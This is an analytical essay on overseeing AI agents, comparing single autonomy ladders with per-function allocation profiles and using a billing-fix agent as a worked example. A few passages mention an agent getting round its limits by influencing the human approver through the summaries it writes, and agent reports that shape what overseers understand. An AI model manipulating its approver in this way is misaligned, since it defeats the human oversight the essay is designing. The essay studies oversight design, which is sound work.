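# Overseeing AI agents by function instead of by a single autonomy level

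## Two ways to describe what an agent may do on its own

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as answering questions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define agents as compound software systems that operate and act within an environment. An agent acts through programs called tools, which may let it browse the web, run code or click buttons on somebody's behalf. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), agents differ from systems that only answer questions because they pursue goals by acting and need not ask permission at each step.

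Handing a job to an agent means giving up some control over how it gets done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) calls this delegation, the transfer of authority to carry out a task. Someone then has to oversee the agent by seeing what it does, approving or refusing what it proposes, correcting its mistakes and stopping it when necessary. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, group such activities under monitoring and intervening. They add that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to take it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the overseer is notified but cannot control the outcome.

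Gaube and colleagues place the people who do a task and the people who oversee it in separate layers. With agents, the same person often does both, because the user who asked for the work also gets the approval requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer.

The *Model AI Governance Framework* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) treats continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists forms of oversight that take less human attention: approval at fixed checkpoints, monitoring while the agent runs, review of its actions in batches, and oversight with the help of other AI systems. To choose among these, an organisation needs some description of how independent the agent is.

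An autonomy level describes what an agent may do on its own by giving the whole system a single rank. Feng and colleagues, for example, define five levels, named after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer). An allocation profile instead divides the agent's work into functions and specifies, for each one, whether a human does it, the agent does it with approval, or the agent does it alone.

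### The billing agent

Suppose a company's billing program charges some customers twice when they change their tariff mid-month. The company asks a software agent to fix the fault, release the fix to the live system and write to the customers who overpaid.

That job has four functions. Planning is deciding what to do and in what order, which includes judging where the fault probably lies, whether to patch one line or rewrite a whole module, and which customers count as affected. Tool use is everything the agent does through other software, such as reading logs, editing code, querying the customer database and running the command that puts the fix live. Verification is checking that the fix works and has broken nothing else, such as by recalculating last month's invoices and comparing them with what customers paid. Communication covers the letters to customers and the agent's reports to its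 overseer. Those reports deserve some suspicion, because if they are the only account of the work, the overseer's understanding of the job can be no better than what the agent reports.

The cuts are not perfectly clean. Running a test is tool use and verification at once. But they are clean enough to show how much two arrangements can differ while both pass for "semi-autonomous":

| Function | Sign-off set-up | Plan-and-check set-up |
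|---|---|---|
| Planning | Agent alone | Human |
| Tool use | Agent, with approval before release | Agent alone |
| Verification | Agent alone | Human |
| Communication | Agent, with approval before letters go out | Agent alone |

In the sign-off set-up, an engineer receives a finished fix, a set of tests that the agent wrote and passed, and a batch of letters, which she approves or rejects. Nothing reaches a customer without her consent, but she did not make the diagnosis, and all her evidence that the fix works comes from the agent that wrote it. The likely failure is that she approves too easily. To do the job well, she needs time, a readable summary of the changes and, ideally, at least one test that the agent did not write.

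The plan-and-check engineer knows the problem much better. She found the fault, told the agent what to change, and will recalculate the invoices herself. But the agent releases the fix and sends the letters before she has checked anything, so if she fails, it will probably be because she catches a mistake too late. She can reverse the release in minutes if the invoices are wrong, but she cannot recall letters telling two thousand people that they are owed money. She needs a quick alarm, a working way to undo the release, and perhaps a delay before the letters go out.

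A manager who called either arrangement semi-autonomous would be right, and would have learned almost nothing about what to ask of the engineer.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of autonomy levels predates AI agents by several decades. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, printed a shorter version in its 2003 human factors design standard. The table below numbers that version from the bottom up and applies each level to the billing agent's decision about how to fix the fault and whether to release the fix.

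| Level | What the computer does | The billing agent's fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The engineer finds and releases a fix herself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The agent lists every fix it can find |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | It lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends one |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | It releases the fix once she says yes |
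| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It releases the fix in half an hour unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | It releases the fix and reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | It reports if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | It reports if it judges a report necessary |
| 10 | Acts without human intervention | She has no part in the release |

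The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 1 to 4 concern who comes up with options and narrows them down. Levels 5 and 6 concern consent. From 7 to 9 the computer always acts, and the levels differ only in what it tells the human afterwards. So the scale combines something like planning, permission and communication, in that order, into a single number. It doesn't cover who verifies the result at any level.

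The scale of levels that people now contrast with function lists originally included such lists. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank described each level and listed what the human and the computer did at that level. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, left out those lists and gave the short table that most later writers copied.

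Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also meant their short table to rate only one part of the work, selecting an action, rather than whole systems. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. A designer can set a high or low level of automation at each stage separately. For the billing fault, the four stages are collecting logs and invoices, working out that a change of tariff triggers the second charge, choosing a patch, and releasing it.

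Stages and functions divide the same job differently. Tool use occurs in the first stage, when the agent reads the logs, and in the last, when it releases the patch. To verify its own fix, the agent goes through most of the stages again, collecting the new invoices, comparing them and deciding whether to keep the fix. Planning falls mostly within the analysis and selection stages. Communication has no obvious stage of its own, because the model grew out of work with pilots and controllers, whose automation did not write to the public. Findings about stages therefore need some translation before they apply to an agent's functions. This is easiest for planning and for tool use that changes something in the world.

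### Capability, authority and oversight

Both ladders and profiles can confuse an agent's capability (what it can do), its authority (what it may do) and its oversight (how people watch it). Suppose the billing agent holds a database password that would let it change any customer's balance, but its instructions allow it only to read balances. A log records every query, but nobody opens it. This agent has a lot of capability, little authority and practically no oversight, a combination that the label "semi-autonomous" would describe poorly.

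*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a system's technical access can exceed its authorisation, and that written restrictions work only when procedures and technical controls enforce them. It adds that a system without permission to act may get round that limit by influencing the person who has it. This could happen in the sign-off set-up, because the engineer bases her approval on a summary the agent writes.

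A less capable agent can also be more autonomous than a more capable one. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. They conclude that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that its capability does not determine that choice.

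The oil company ExxonMobil has put this separation into practice. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate every agent on two five-level scales, one for its capability and one for the autonomy the company allows it. One of their systems repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it locates a gap, reads the job logs to diagnose the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. They judge it capable of level 4, at which an agent pursues a goal without anyone approving its individual actions. They deploy it at level 3, where a human supervisor approves consequential actions, because an uncontrolled refill job can corrupt downstream data systems. They add that the company could drop it to level 2, where it would only recommend repairs, without reassessing its capability.

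Their other case is a system that helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It is capable of level 3 but works at level 2 and only gives advice. Zheng and colleagues give two main reasons for keeping it at a lower level than the data agent. There is no independent record to check its conclusions against, and the equipment it advises on is hard to replace once it is down a well. The data agent's output can be checked against a known truth, and its repairs can be undone.

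Those are good reasons, and they sit a little awkwardly with a single rank. In the billing job the answers differ from one function to the next. A release is easy to reverse and a letter is not. Invoices are easy to check against payments, while the decision to patch one line instead of rewriting a module may take a year to prove right or wrong. If checking and reversing are what should limit an agent's authority, then they seem to call for different limits on different parts of its work. (Zheng and colleagues would presumably answer that the company can set the level by the riskiest part, which is safe but may hold back everything else.)

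Their framework separates capability from authority more cleanly than it separates authority from oversight. The nicknames of its allowed levels, from "hands on" through "eyes on" to "mind off", describe the human's attention as much as the agent's permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines authorisation and oversight separately. Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts within a mandate from the person or organisation it works for. Oversight means keeping its activity visible, so that the humans responsible can interpret it and intervene. For example, a company worried about the billing agent's letters could take away its authority to send them, or leave that authority in place and have someone read one letter in twenty before it goes out.

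### What oversight asks of a person

Research on older automation uses two terms to describe the people who work with it. Situation awareness is how well a person understands a system's current state and what it will do next. Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task after the automation that was doing it fails.

Gaube and colleagues count handover, in which a human takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, as the least demanding way for oversight to work. Even then, the human needs enough situation awareness to take control safely. The FAA's 2003 standard treats the danger that people will be unable to take over as a design problem. Systems must not rely so heavily on automation, or on human skills that automation has weakened, that people can no longer recover from an emergency or operate the system by hand. The standard also requires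 training in switching from automated to conventional operation, since users have to recognise the failure before they can take over.

If the billing agent stops halfway through a release, the plan-and-check engineer probably already knows what the fix was supposed to do, while the sign-off engineer may be opening the code for the first time, with customers waiting. An experiment can test this guess by having people work under different arrangements, making the automation fail, and measuring how they cope.

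### Is one level enough?

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which reports an experiment with a dynamic control task, describes the practice that preceded levels of automation as binary function allocation, in which designers gave each task either to the human or to the machine. Researchers adopted intermediate levels to improve on this by keeping the operator involved, which they hoped would improve situation awareness and make it easier for the human to step back in. Some have since turned against levels. The bluntest rejection came from a US Defense Science Board task force, whose report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to address misconceptions about autonomy in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*.

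Simplicity is also an argument for ladders. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk staff have to apply these schemes alongside engineers, and that people apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. Four functions with three possible settings each make 81 profiles, which are harder to remember than a ladder of five or ten levels.

Is a single autonomy level enough to decide how people should oversee an agent, and if not, is a list of functions better?

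One level is enough if any two arrangements that share a level call for the same oversight. Arrangements can differ and still meet that test, so the fact that 81 profiles must share ten levels doesn't show that one level is too few. In the billing example, though, the differences that a level leaves out do seem to change the overseer's job. A defender of ladders could fairly reply that each set-up should be ranked by the most consequential thing the agent does. Sign-off would then be at level 5, because the agent acts after approval, and plan-and-check at level 7, because the agent acts and then reports. This ranking correctly marks plan-and-check as the arrangement in which a bad letter can get out. But it also makes sign-off look more closely supervised, even though nobody except the agent has tested the fix.

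Even if a single autonomy level is not enough, a profile that lists each function separately may not be better. People may be unable to separate the functions in practice, so that deciding who verifies also decides who plans. Or the profile may describe the overseer's job accurately without helping anyone do it. The extra complexity is justified only if people working under a well-chosen profile catch more of the agent's errors, keep a better understanding of what it is doing, or recover better when it fails than people whose oversight is based on a single level.

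## Function allocation theory and why a profile does not reduce to one number

Function allocation is the division of a system's work between people and machines. Research on it began with a 1951 report on air traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. One chapter compared the abilities of people with those of the machines of the day, and later writers named this comparison the Fitts list. The table paraphrases the list's 11 statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them in full.

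| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Keeping a great deal in memory for years and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
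| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Taken literally, the list amounts to a rule that we should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do, and recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills could also matter. By 1962 Fitts had turned against the exercise, calling it "trivial and somewhat misleading".

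The same report also ranked whole systems, from fully automatic control, through automatic control that people monitor and semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, to control by people using data from machines. Research on function allocation therefore began with a ranking as well as a list, 27 years before Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. Fitts's group doubted that people could watch a complex automatic machine and then take over when it broke down. They argued that a controller can't decide sensibly in an emergency without having understood the traffic shortly before it. A designer couldn't tell from either the list or the ranking whether a given arrangement meets that condition.

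In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan objected to the list on the grounds that if people are comparable to machines, then machines can replace them, and the comparison ends by designing people out of the system. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list includes human abilities, such as judgment, that nobody could describe in mechanical terms. Other critics had more practical objections. The list doesn't help a designer assign a function that both parties do equally well, or that neither does well, an objection that de Winter and Dodou credit to a 1985 paper by Harold Price, among others. It also gives only the direction of each comparison, not the size of the difference, so a designer still has to find out how well people and machines perform a given function in the system at hand.

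Longer lists did not solve this. The research firm BioTechnology, Inc. reviewed the methods that followed Fitts and found several expanded lists, along with simulations and procedural guides. The firm also prepared a method for allocating control functions in nuclear power plants for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In its report on that method, it calls the allocation "an intractable problem" that gets worse as systems become more complex.

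The company with the billing agent is in much the same position. It would need separate error rates for diagnosing faults, releasing fixes, checking invoices and writing letters, both for its engineers and for the agent. It would also need to measure the agent again whenever the underlying model changed.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains the allocations people have already made. They argue that it captures the main regularity in automation, that people automate what machines do better. They add that more detailed methods tend to apply only to narrow cases. One such method uses a driver's age and speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long a car should delay its messages. Their defence is fair, but explaining past allocations doesn't give a company a method for making new ones.

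The left-hand column is also out of date. De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that machine learning had enabled computers to reason inductively, and language-model agents now plan, improvise when commands fail and test their own work. If an agent can recalculate invoices more accurately than a tired engineer, the rule, taken literally, would have it verify its own fix. Comparing ability alone leaves out the value of having somebody other than the agent check the work.

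### Choosing a level for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the 2000 paper by Parasuraman and his co-authors, examines how automation affects the person who works with it. It argues that automation changes human work instead of simply replacing it, and can create new work in coordinating with the machine. The paper's design procedure follows from this argument.

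1. The designer chooses one of the four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, carrying it out).
2. The designer picks a provisional level for that stage, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.
3. The designer asks how that level would affect human performance. This covers workload, situation awareness, loss of skill, and complacency, which means checking automation too little because it usually works. If the effects look bad, the designer changes the level and asks again.
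4. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and what a wrong decision or action would cost. This can move the level a second time.
5. The designer repeats the process for the other stages.

In the carrying-out stage of the billing job, the agent could release the fix and then report it, which is level 7 on the ten-level scale. The engineer might stop reading the reports after fifty clean releases, which is a reason to drop to level 5, where she has to approve each one. But she can reverse a bad release in minutes, so level 6, which gives her half an hour to veto it, may be enough. The letters belong to the same stage, but nobody can recall them, so they should probably stay at level 5. Even a separate level for each stage is too coarse here, because mistakes in two actions within one stage can have very different consequences.

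Human performance comes before reliability in this procedure, so a very reliable system can fail the test if its operator would be unable to help during a rare breakdown.

The two tests also depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 200 batches of letters contains a mistake that costs £10,000 to put right, an expected cost of £50 a batch. If reading a batch costs £30 of the engineer's time, her approval saves money only if she catches more than 60% of the bad batches. Her catch rate depends on how complacent she has become, which depends on how often the letters are wrong and how much she has to approve. The designer therefore has to apply the tests more than once, and still needs error rates that the Fitts list does not supply.

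The four resulting levels need not match. A hospital could fully automate diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor, or it could have a doctor's diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of treatment. Thomas Sheridan, who had helped devise the ten-level scale, also helped develop this method, which produces a profile.

The procedure gives designers no formula for weighing one effect against another, such as when a higher level would cut the engineer's workload but weaken her grasp of the code. Researchers also dispute whether designers can predict such effects at all. Jamieson and Skraaning report that models of this kind have been of little use in predicting performance on complex process control tasks, and suggest that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*,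 defends the approach and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can address some of the concerns about its use in design. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, the third step is the weak point. A company could still list the stages and choose a level for each, but it would have to try the arrangement out to learn how it affects the engineer.

### Which profile has more autonomy?

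Parasuraman and his co-authors allow the levels to differ between stages, but that alone doesn't prove that a single number, such as their sum or average, would lose anything important. The case against combining the levels is easiest to see with the four functions of an agent's work.

A function scores 0 if the human does it, 1 if the agent does it with approval and 2 if the agent does it alone. A profile lists the scores for planning, tool use, verification and communication, in that order. The sign-off set-up, in which the engineer approves the release and the letters, has the profile (2,1,2,1). The plan-and-check set-up, in which she makes the diagnosis and checks the invoices, has the profile (0,2,0,2).

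One profile clearly has more autonomy than another if it is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. By this rule, (2,1,0,1) has more autonomy than (1,1,0,1), because the only difference is that the agent no longer needs approval for its plans. But the rule cannot rank two profiles when one is higher on planning and the other is higher on verification.

The 81 possible profiles make 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs. On a single function, a second score can be at least as high as the first in six ways: (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2). For four functions, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 ways. Of these, 81 compare a profile with itself, which leaves 1,215 pairs that the rule can rank. It cannot rank the other 2,025, or 62.5% of all pairs.

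That percentage depends on how finely one divides the work. The rule fails to rank 25% of pairs with two functions, about 46% with three, and about 74% with five. The percentage is the share of pairs that some other criterion would have to rank to place every profile on a single scale. It counts every profile equally, including some that no company would choose, so a manager won't necessarily have trouble with five comparisons in eight.

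Adding up the scores gives every profile a total from 0 to 8, and 19 profiles share the total of 4. Of the 2,025 pairs that the rule can't rank, the total ties 513 and puts the other 1,512 in an order that the rule doesn't support. In one of those 1,512 pairs, sign-off totals 6 and plan-and-check totals 4, so sign-off is more autonomous by this measure. Ranking each set-up by the most consequential thing the agent does is also a sensible way to get a single number, but it gave the opposite order, with sign-off at level 5 and plan-and-check at level 7.

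### The case that degree of automation cannot rank

Research on older automation ran into the same difficulty. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Christopher Wickens, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) defines degree of automation by how much authority the machine has and how late in the four stages the automation is applied. The degree rises with more authority, a later stage, or both. Two systems, A and B, can then differ in four ways, shown here for the billing fault.

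| Case | System A | System B | More automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same stage, different levels | Lists three possible fixes | Recommends one fix | B |
| 2. Different stages, same level | Decides on the diagnosis alone | Decides on the fix alone | B |
| 3. B has a later stage and a higher level | Suggests a diagnosis | Decides on the fix alone | B |
| 4. B has a later stage but a lower level | Decides on the diagnosis alone | Suggests a fix | Undefined |

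Case 4 has no answer because the definition ranks stages and levels without measuring the distance between them. Comparing the two systems would require knowing how many steps of authority a later stage is equivalent to. Nobody had produced such a measure by 2014, when the case appeared in the research literature, and it may be impossible to produce one. Researchers have pooled 18 experiments on degree of automation, but none compared a pair like Case 4, so the results cannot show which system in such a pair is safer.

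In terms of degree of automation, the stage of choosing an action ranks above the stage of analysing information. Functions are harder to rank in this respect, because planning, tool use, verification and communication have no agreed order. An agent may verify before it acts, afterwards or both, and may write to its overseer at any point.

Even a clear ranking of systems by degree of automation doesn't determine how well people will handle failures. Wickens warned in 2013 that a higher degree of automation doesn't necessarily worsen people's response to failures, and suggested that intuitive displays and training for unexpected events might keep it from doing so. An engineer who can clearly see an agent's changes could respond better than one who supervises a less automated agent through a confusing log.

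### Two profiles with the same total

The problem with using a total is clearest when two profiles have the same total but lead to different results. The numbers in this example are invented.

The profiles (2,1,0,1) and (0,1,2,1) both add up to 4, but they assign planning and verification differently. With (2,1,0,1), the agent plans and the human verifies, while with (0,1,2,1), the human plans and the agent verifies its own work. Tool use and communication need approval in both.

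Suppose 5% of the company's runs contain an error in either arrangement, or 50 in every 1,000. If a human check catches 80% of these errors, 10 go uncaught. If the agent's check of its own work catches 40%, 30 go uncaught.

This comparison assumes that a human planner would make as many errors as the agent, but a human might make fewer. Having people plan would be as good as having them check if it cut the original error rate from 5% to about 1.7%, because 60% of 1.7% is about 1%. We can't tell from the total of 4 whether people plan that much better than the agent.

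Besides uncaught errors, it matters how easily a person can take over from the agent. If the agent stops halfway through a release, an engineer who made the plan will probably find it easier to take over than one who was waiting to check the result. The same company could reasonably prefer (2,1,0,1) for work in which errors are expensive and (0,1,2,1) for work in which interruptions are. Neither preference depends on the agent's total autonomy.

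### Giving some functions more weight

Someone who wants a single number can use a weighted total instead of a plain one. If verification counts three times as much as each of the other functions, (2,1,0,1) scores 4 and (0,1,2,1) scores 8, so the arrangement with more uncaught errors now scores higher.

The choice of three as the weight needs a justification. The sensible way to decide how much more an unchecked agent should count than an unsupervised planner is to find out how many errors each check catches and how much harm each error does, which requires knowledge about the separate functions. Once the company has that knowledge, a weighted score may be a useful summary, for instance to decide which agents to audit first. But an engineer who knew only that her agent scored 8 would not know whether she was supposed to make the plan, because (2,2,1,1) also scores 8 with the same weights,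 and in that profile the agent plans and uses its tools alone while the human approves its checks.

A weighted sum can give each of the 81 profiles a unique number. If the four scores are weighted by 27, 9, 3 and 1, anyone who knows the weights can recover the whole profile from the total. But a higher total would not mean more autonomy in any useful sense. An agent that only drafts plans for approval, (1,0,0,0), would score 27, while an agent that uses its tools, checks its work and writes to customers without asking anyone, (0,2,2,2), would score 26.

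A more serious problem arises when the effect of one function depends on who performs another. Suppose that people and agents are both worse at finding mistakes in plans they made themselves. The error rate is still 5%, but a human check catches 80% of errors in the agent's plans and only 60% in the human's own. The agent's check catches 40% of errors in a human's plans and only 10% in its own. These numbers are also invented. The table shows the share of runs that end with an uncaught error.

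| | Human verifies | Agent verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Human plans | 2% | 3% |
| Agent plans | 1% | 4.5% |

In this example, moving planning to the agent halves uncaught errors if the human verifies but raises them by half if the agent verifies. A score meant to rise with uncaught errors therefore cannot give planning a fixed weight, because the weight would have to be negative in the first case and positive in the second. The effect here depends on whether the planner and the verifier are different parties, which cannot be determined from either function alone.

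The company could drop fixed weights and rank the four arrangements by their rate of uncaught errors, which would also give each a single number. It would have to calculate that number from the profile and the rates at which each party catches the other's mistakes, and the number would measure errors rather than level of autonomy. If the company later cared more about how quickly an engineer can take over, it would need to return to the profile and might rank the arrangements differently.

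Interactions like this also complicate profiles. If the right choice for verification depends on who plans, an organisation can't decide on each function separately and has to judge the profile as a whole. Some researchers go further and deny that the functions can be separated at all.

### When a single level is enough

A level does its job when every profile in use lies on one ascending chain, meaning that each step up raises at least one function and lowers none. The billing company could, for example, allow only these five arrangements:

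| Company level | Profile | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0,0,0) | The engineer does everything |
| 1 | (0,1,0,0) | The agent uses tools with approval |
| 2 | (1,1,0,1) | The agent also drafts plans and letters for approval |
| 3 | (1,2,0,1) | The agent no longer needs approval for tool use |
| 4 | (2,2,1,2) | The agent needs approval only for its checks |

When an engineer can look up exactly what "level 3" requires of her, and level 3 always means more autonomy than level 2, the level is a short name for a profile and loses no information. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* defines its levels similarly, using schemes that allocate generic control functions between a human and a computer. Such levels give a designer far more information than a bare ranking, but they would form a strict ladder only if each scheme automated every function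 at least as much as the scheme below it.

This is a good argument for levels in an organisation with only a few kinds of agent. The organisation can train people and write one checklist for each level, and its lawyers don't have to deal with the other 76 profiles. But with four functions and three settings, even the longest possible chain includes only nine of the 81 profiles. There are 2,520 different chains of that length, so two companies could each adopt a proper nine-level ladder and mean different things by level 5.

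A ladder also cannot represent an arrangement that matches none of its levels. Suppose another department wants the sign-off set-up, (2,1,2,1). This gives the agent more freedom than company level 3 to plan and verify, but less to use its tools. The company can refuse the request or redesign the arrangement to fit one of the five levels. If it instead assigns the agent to the nearest level, the engineer may get a checklist that assumes she verifies the fix when only the agent does.

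### Human control as a second axis

Another alternative to the single scale is to use two scales. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that automation and human control are separate axes, and that one-dimensional levels wrongly imply that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman had used the one-dimensional scale in a textbook before coming to this view.

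The two axes make four regions. An airbag has high automation and low human control because no one has time to make a decision during a crash. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano has high human control and low automation, and people do these things largely because they want to do them themselves. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. Shneiderman wants designers of systems for complex, poorly understood tasks to aim for high levels of both, as with surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs.

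Shneiderman accepts that full automation is right for some tasks. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* starts any allocation with a similar condition. Designers need to divide the work only if full automation is either not mandatory or not achievable. They do need to divide the billing job, because nothing about a double charge makes full automation mandatory.

Shneiderman also criticises the four-stage model, arguing that it still implies full automation is the goal. This seems unfair to the design procedure, which can lower a level at the third step and again at the fourth. The criticism applies better to the ten-level table when people read it alone, as a sequence that systems ought to move up.

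The two axes do distinguish some profiles that have the same total. Shneiderman's axes have no units in the original, but one way to put numbers on them is to count automation as the number of functions that the agent performs, with or without approval, and human control as the number that the human performs or approves. An agent that does everything with approval, (1,1,1,1), then scores 4 on both axes. One that plans and uses its tools alone while the human verifies and communicates, (2,2,0,0), scores 2 on both, although the two profiles have the same total of 4.

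The two axes don't distinguish (2,1,0,1) from (0,1,2,1), the pair in which the human check let through a third as many errors as the agent's. In both profiles, the agent performs three functions and the human performs or approves three. Twelve of the 81 profiles share that position. Counting this way sorts the profiles into 15 groups, compared with 9 for the total, but a profile's position still doesn't show who verifies.

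Shneiderman's idea of control also includes whether people know that the automation exists and how to switch it off, which a profile leaves out. One of his examples of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. The manual did not mention it, and pilots had no training in how to override it. In a profile, software that acts alone scores 2 whether or not people have this knowledge. The billing company has to record that separately, for example by noting who can stop a release, how long it takes them, and when they last tried.

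## The objection that functions cannot be cleanly separated

A profile lists jobs and assigns each one to somebody. It leaves out the work that appears between the jobs once a machine has taken some of them over. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, turned this gap into an objection to function allocation methods in general. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list and its descendants. Set out as premises, their argument runs roughly as follows:

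1. Lists of who does what assume substitution, meaning that a machine can take over a function and leave the rest of the work as it was.
2. In practice, the handover changes the work that people keep, and they have to adapt their skills and routines.
3. It also creates coordination work that nobody did before, because people and machines now have to fit their work together.
4. A list of who does what therefore misdescribes the resulting work, and refining the list won't fix this.

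The plan-and-check engineer's profile assigns planning to the human, as it would have before the company had an agent. But when she fixed faults herself, her plan could be a few words on a notepad, and she would notice halfway through if it was wrong. Now she has to write the plan out, guess where the agent might misread it, and specify details she would once have settled while typing. Verification has changed too, since she is checking code she didn't write. And the profile has no row for answering the agent's questions or noticing that it has been stuck for an hour.

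Autonomy levels have the same problem, because a level usually describes the same division of work in fewer words. (The old ten-level scale does slightly better than a profile in one respect, because its rules on vetoes and reports are coordination of a sort.)

People who favour choosing a level for each stage accept much of this. Parasuraman and colleagues started from the same premise about human work but used it to adjust the levels. Dekker and Woods concluded that designers should instead ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

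I find their argument convincing against anyone who assigns functions one at a time by comparing abilities. It is weaker against a designer who makes a provisional list, works out what new tasks it creates, adds them and then reconsiders, because she isn't assuming substitution. But she still needs a way to find the new tasks, and a list of the old ones won't provide it.

### Designing for interdependence

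*Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, 2017) proposes that designers start from interdependence, the ways in which one party's work relies on or limits what another party does. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) had already set out the method, which has three requirements.

Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and what the other knows about the task and surroundings. Predictability means each party acts consistently enough for the other to plan around its actions. Directability means each party can influence what the other does. All three apply in both directions, so a robot also needs a way to learn what its operator intends.

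Their 2017 example is a robot deciding where to put its feet. Suppose that a two-legged robot has to cross rubble while a human operator watches from elsewhere. An interdependence table breaks the job into steps and rates each party twice on every step. As the performer, a party may be able to do the step reliably, do it with some mistakes, contribute but need help, or not do it at all. As a supporter, its help may make the step faster, make it more reliable, be essential, or be impossible. The designer then works out what each useful kind of help would require. Here is a simplified table for the rubble, with ratings chosen for illustration and only the operator's support shown:

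| Step | Robot as performer | Operator as supporter | What that help requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the ground | Reliable | Cannot help | Nothing |
| Judge which spots will bear weight | Makes some mistakes | Makes it more reliable | A view of the ground that the robot has measured |
| Choose the footsteps | Makes some mistakes | Makes it more reliable | The planned footsteps, shown in advance, and a way to move one |
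| Take the steps | Makes some mistakes | Makes it more reliable | A live view and a way to halt the robot |

On the ten-level scale, a robot that walks only after the operator approves its path is at level 5, whether the operator's screen shows every planned footstep laid over the rubble or only a button marked "proceed". An operator who sees only the button can approve the path but has no basis for doing so. The level is also the same whether the operator can move one bad footstep or must reject the whole path.

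The table also records abilities that the current arrangement doesn't use. If the operator can choose footsteps unaided, the operator can take over that task when the robot's planner fails. Neelam Naikar made a related criticism of levels in 2018. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises it as the difference between "who does what" and "who can do what". For an overseer who may have to take over, knowing who can do what is at least as important as knowing who does it.

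### What the engineer must see to check a fix

The same analysis shows how a human check on the billing agent can become ineffective. In the profile (2,1,0,1), for example, the agent plans and the engineer verifies. The agent decides that the double charge affects customers who changed tariff mid-month, finds 2,000 of them and writes a fix. It misses 300 more who also moved house that month, because a different part of the program bills them.

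The engineer receives the list of 2,000, recalculates every invoice on it and finds that all of them are right. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the other 300, because the mistake lies in how the agent chose the list. To find it, she needs observability, which here means seeing the diagnosis, the rule for picking customers, the test results and what the tests covered. She also needs to know when the release and the letters are due, so that she can finish checking first, and to be able to change the rule and have the agent run the job again.

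In the earlier comparison, a human check caught 80% of the 50 errors in every 1,000 runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of the 50 are mistakes in the plan and 30 are mistakes in carrying it out. If the engineer cannot see the plan, she catches none of the first 20 and 80% of the other 30, which is 24. That leaves 26 errors uncaught instead of 10, although the profile is (2,1,0,1) in both cases. The agent's check of its own work left 30, so the company is paying for a human verifier who catches only four more errors than the agent did.

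A verifier doesn't always need the plan. The engineer could ignore it and compare every customer's invoice with that customer's tariff history, which would turn up the missing 300. This check may even be better, because reading the agent's diagnosis first could lead her to accept its idea of the problem. But she would need access to all the billing records and time to go through them. Either way, "human verifies" describes a real safeguard only if somebody has worked out what the verification depends on.

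Letting her see the plan doesn't give her authority over it. The agent still plans alone and planning still scores 2, so adjusting the scores can't recover the missing information.

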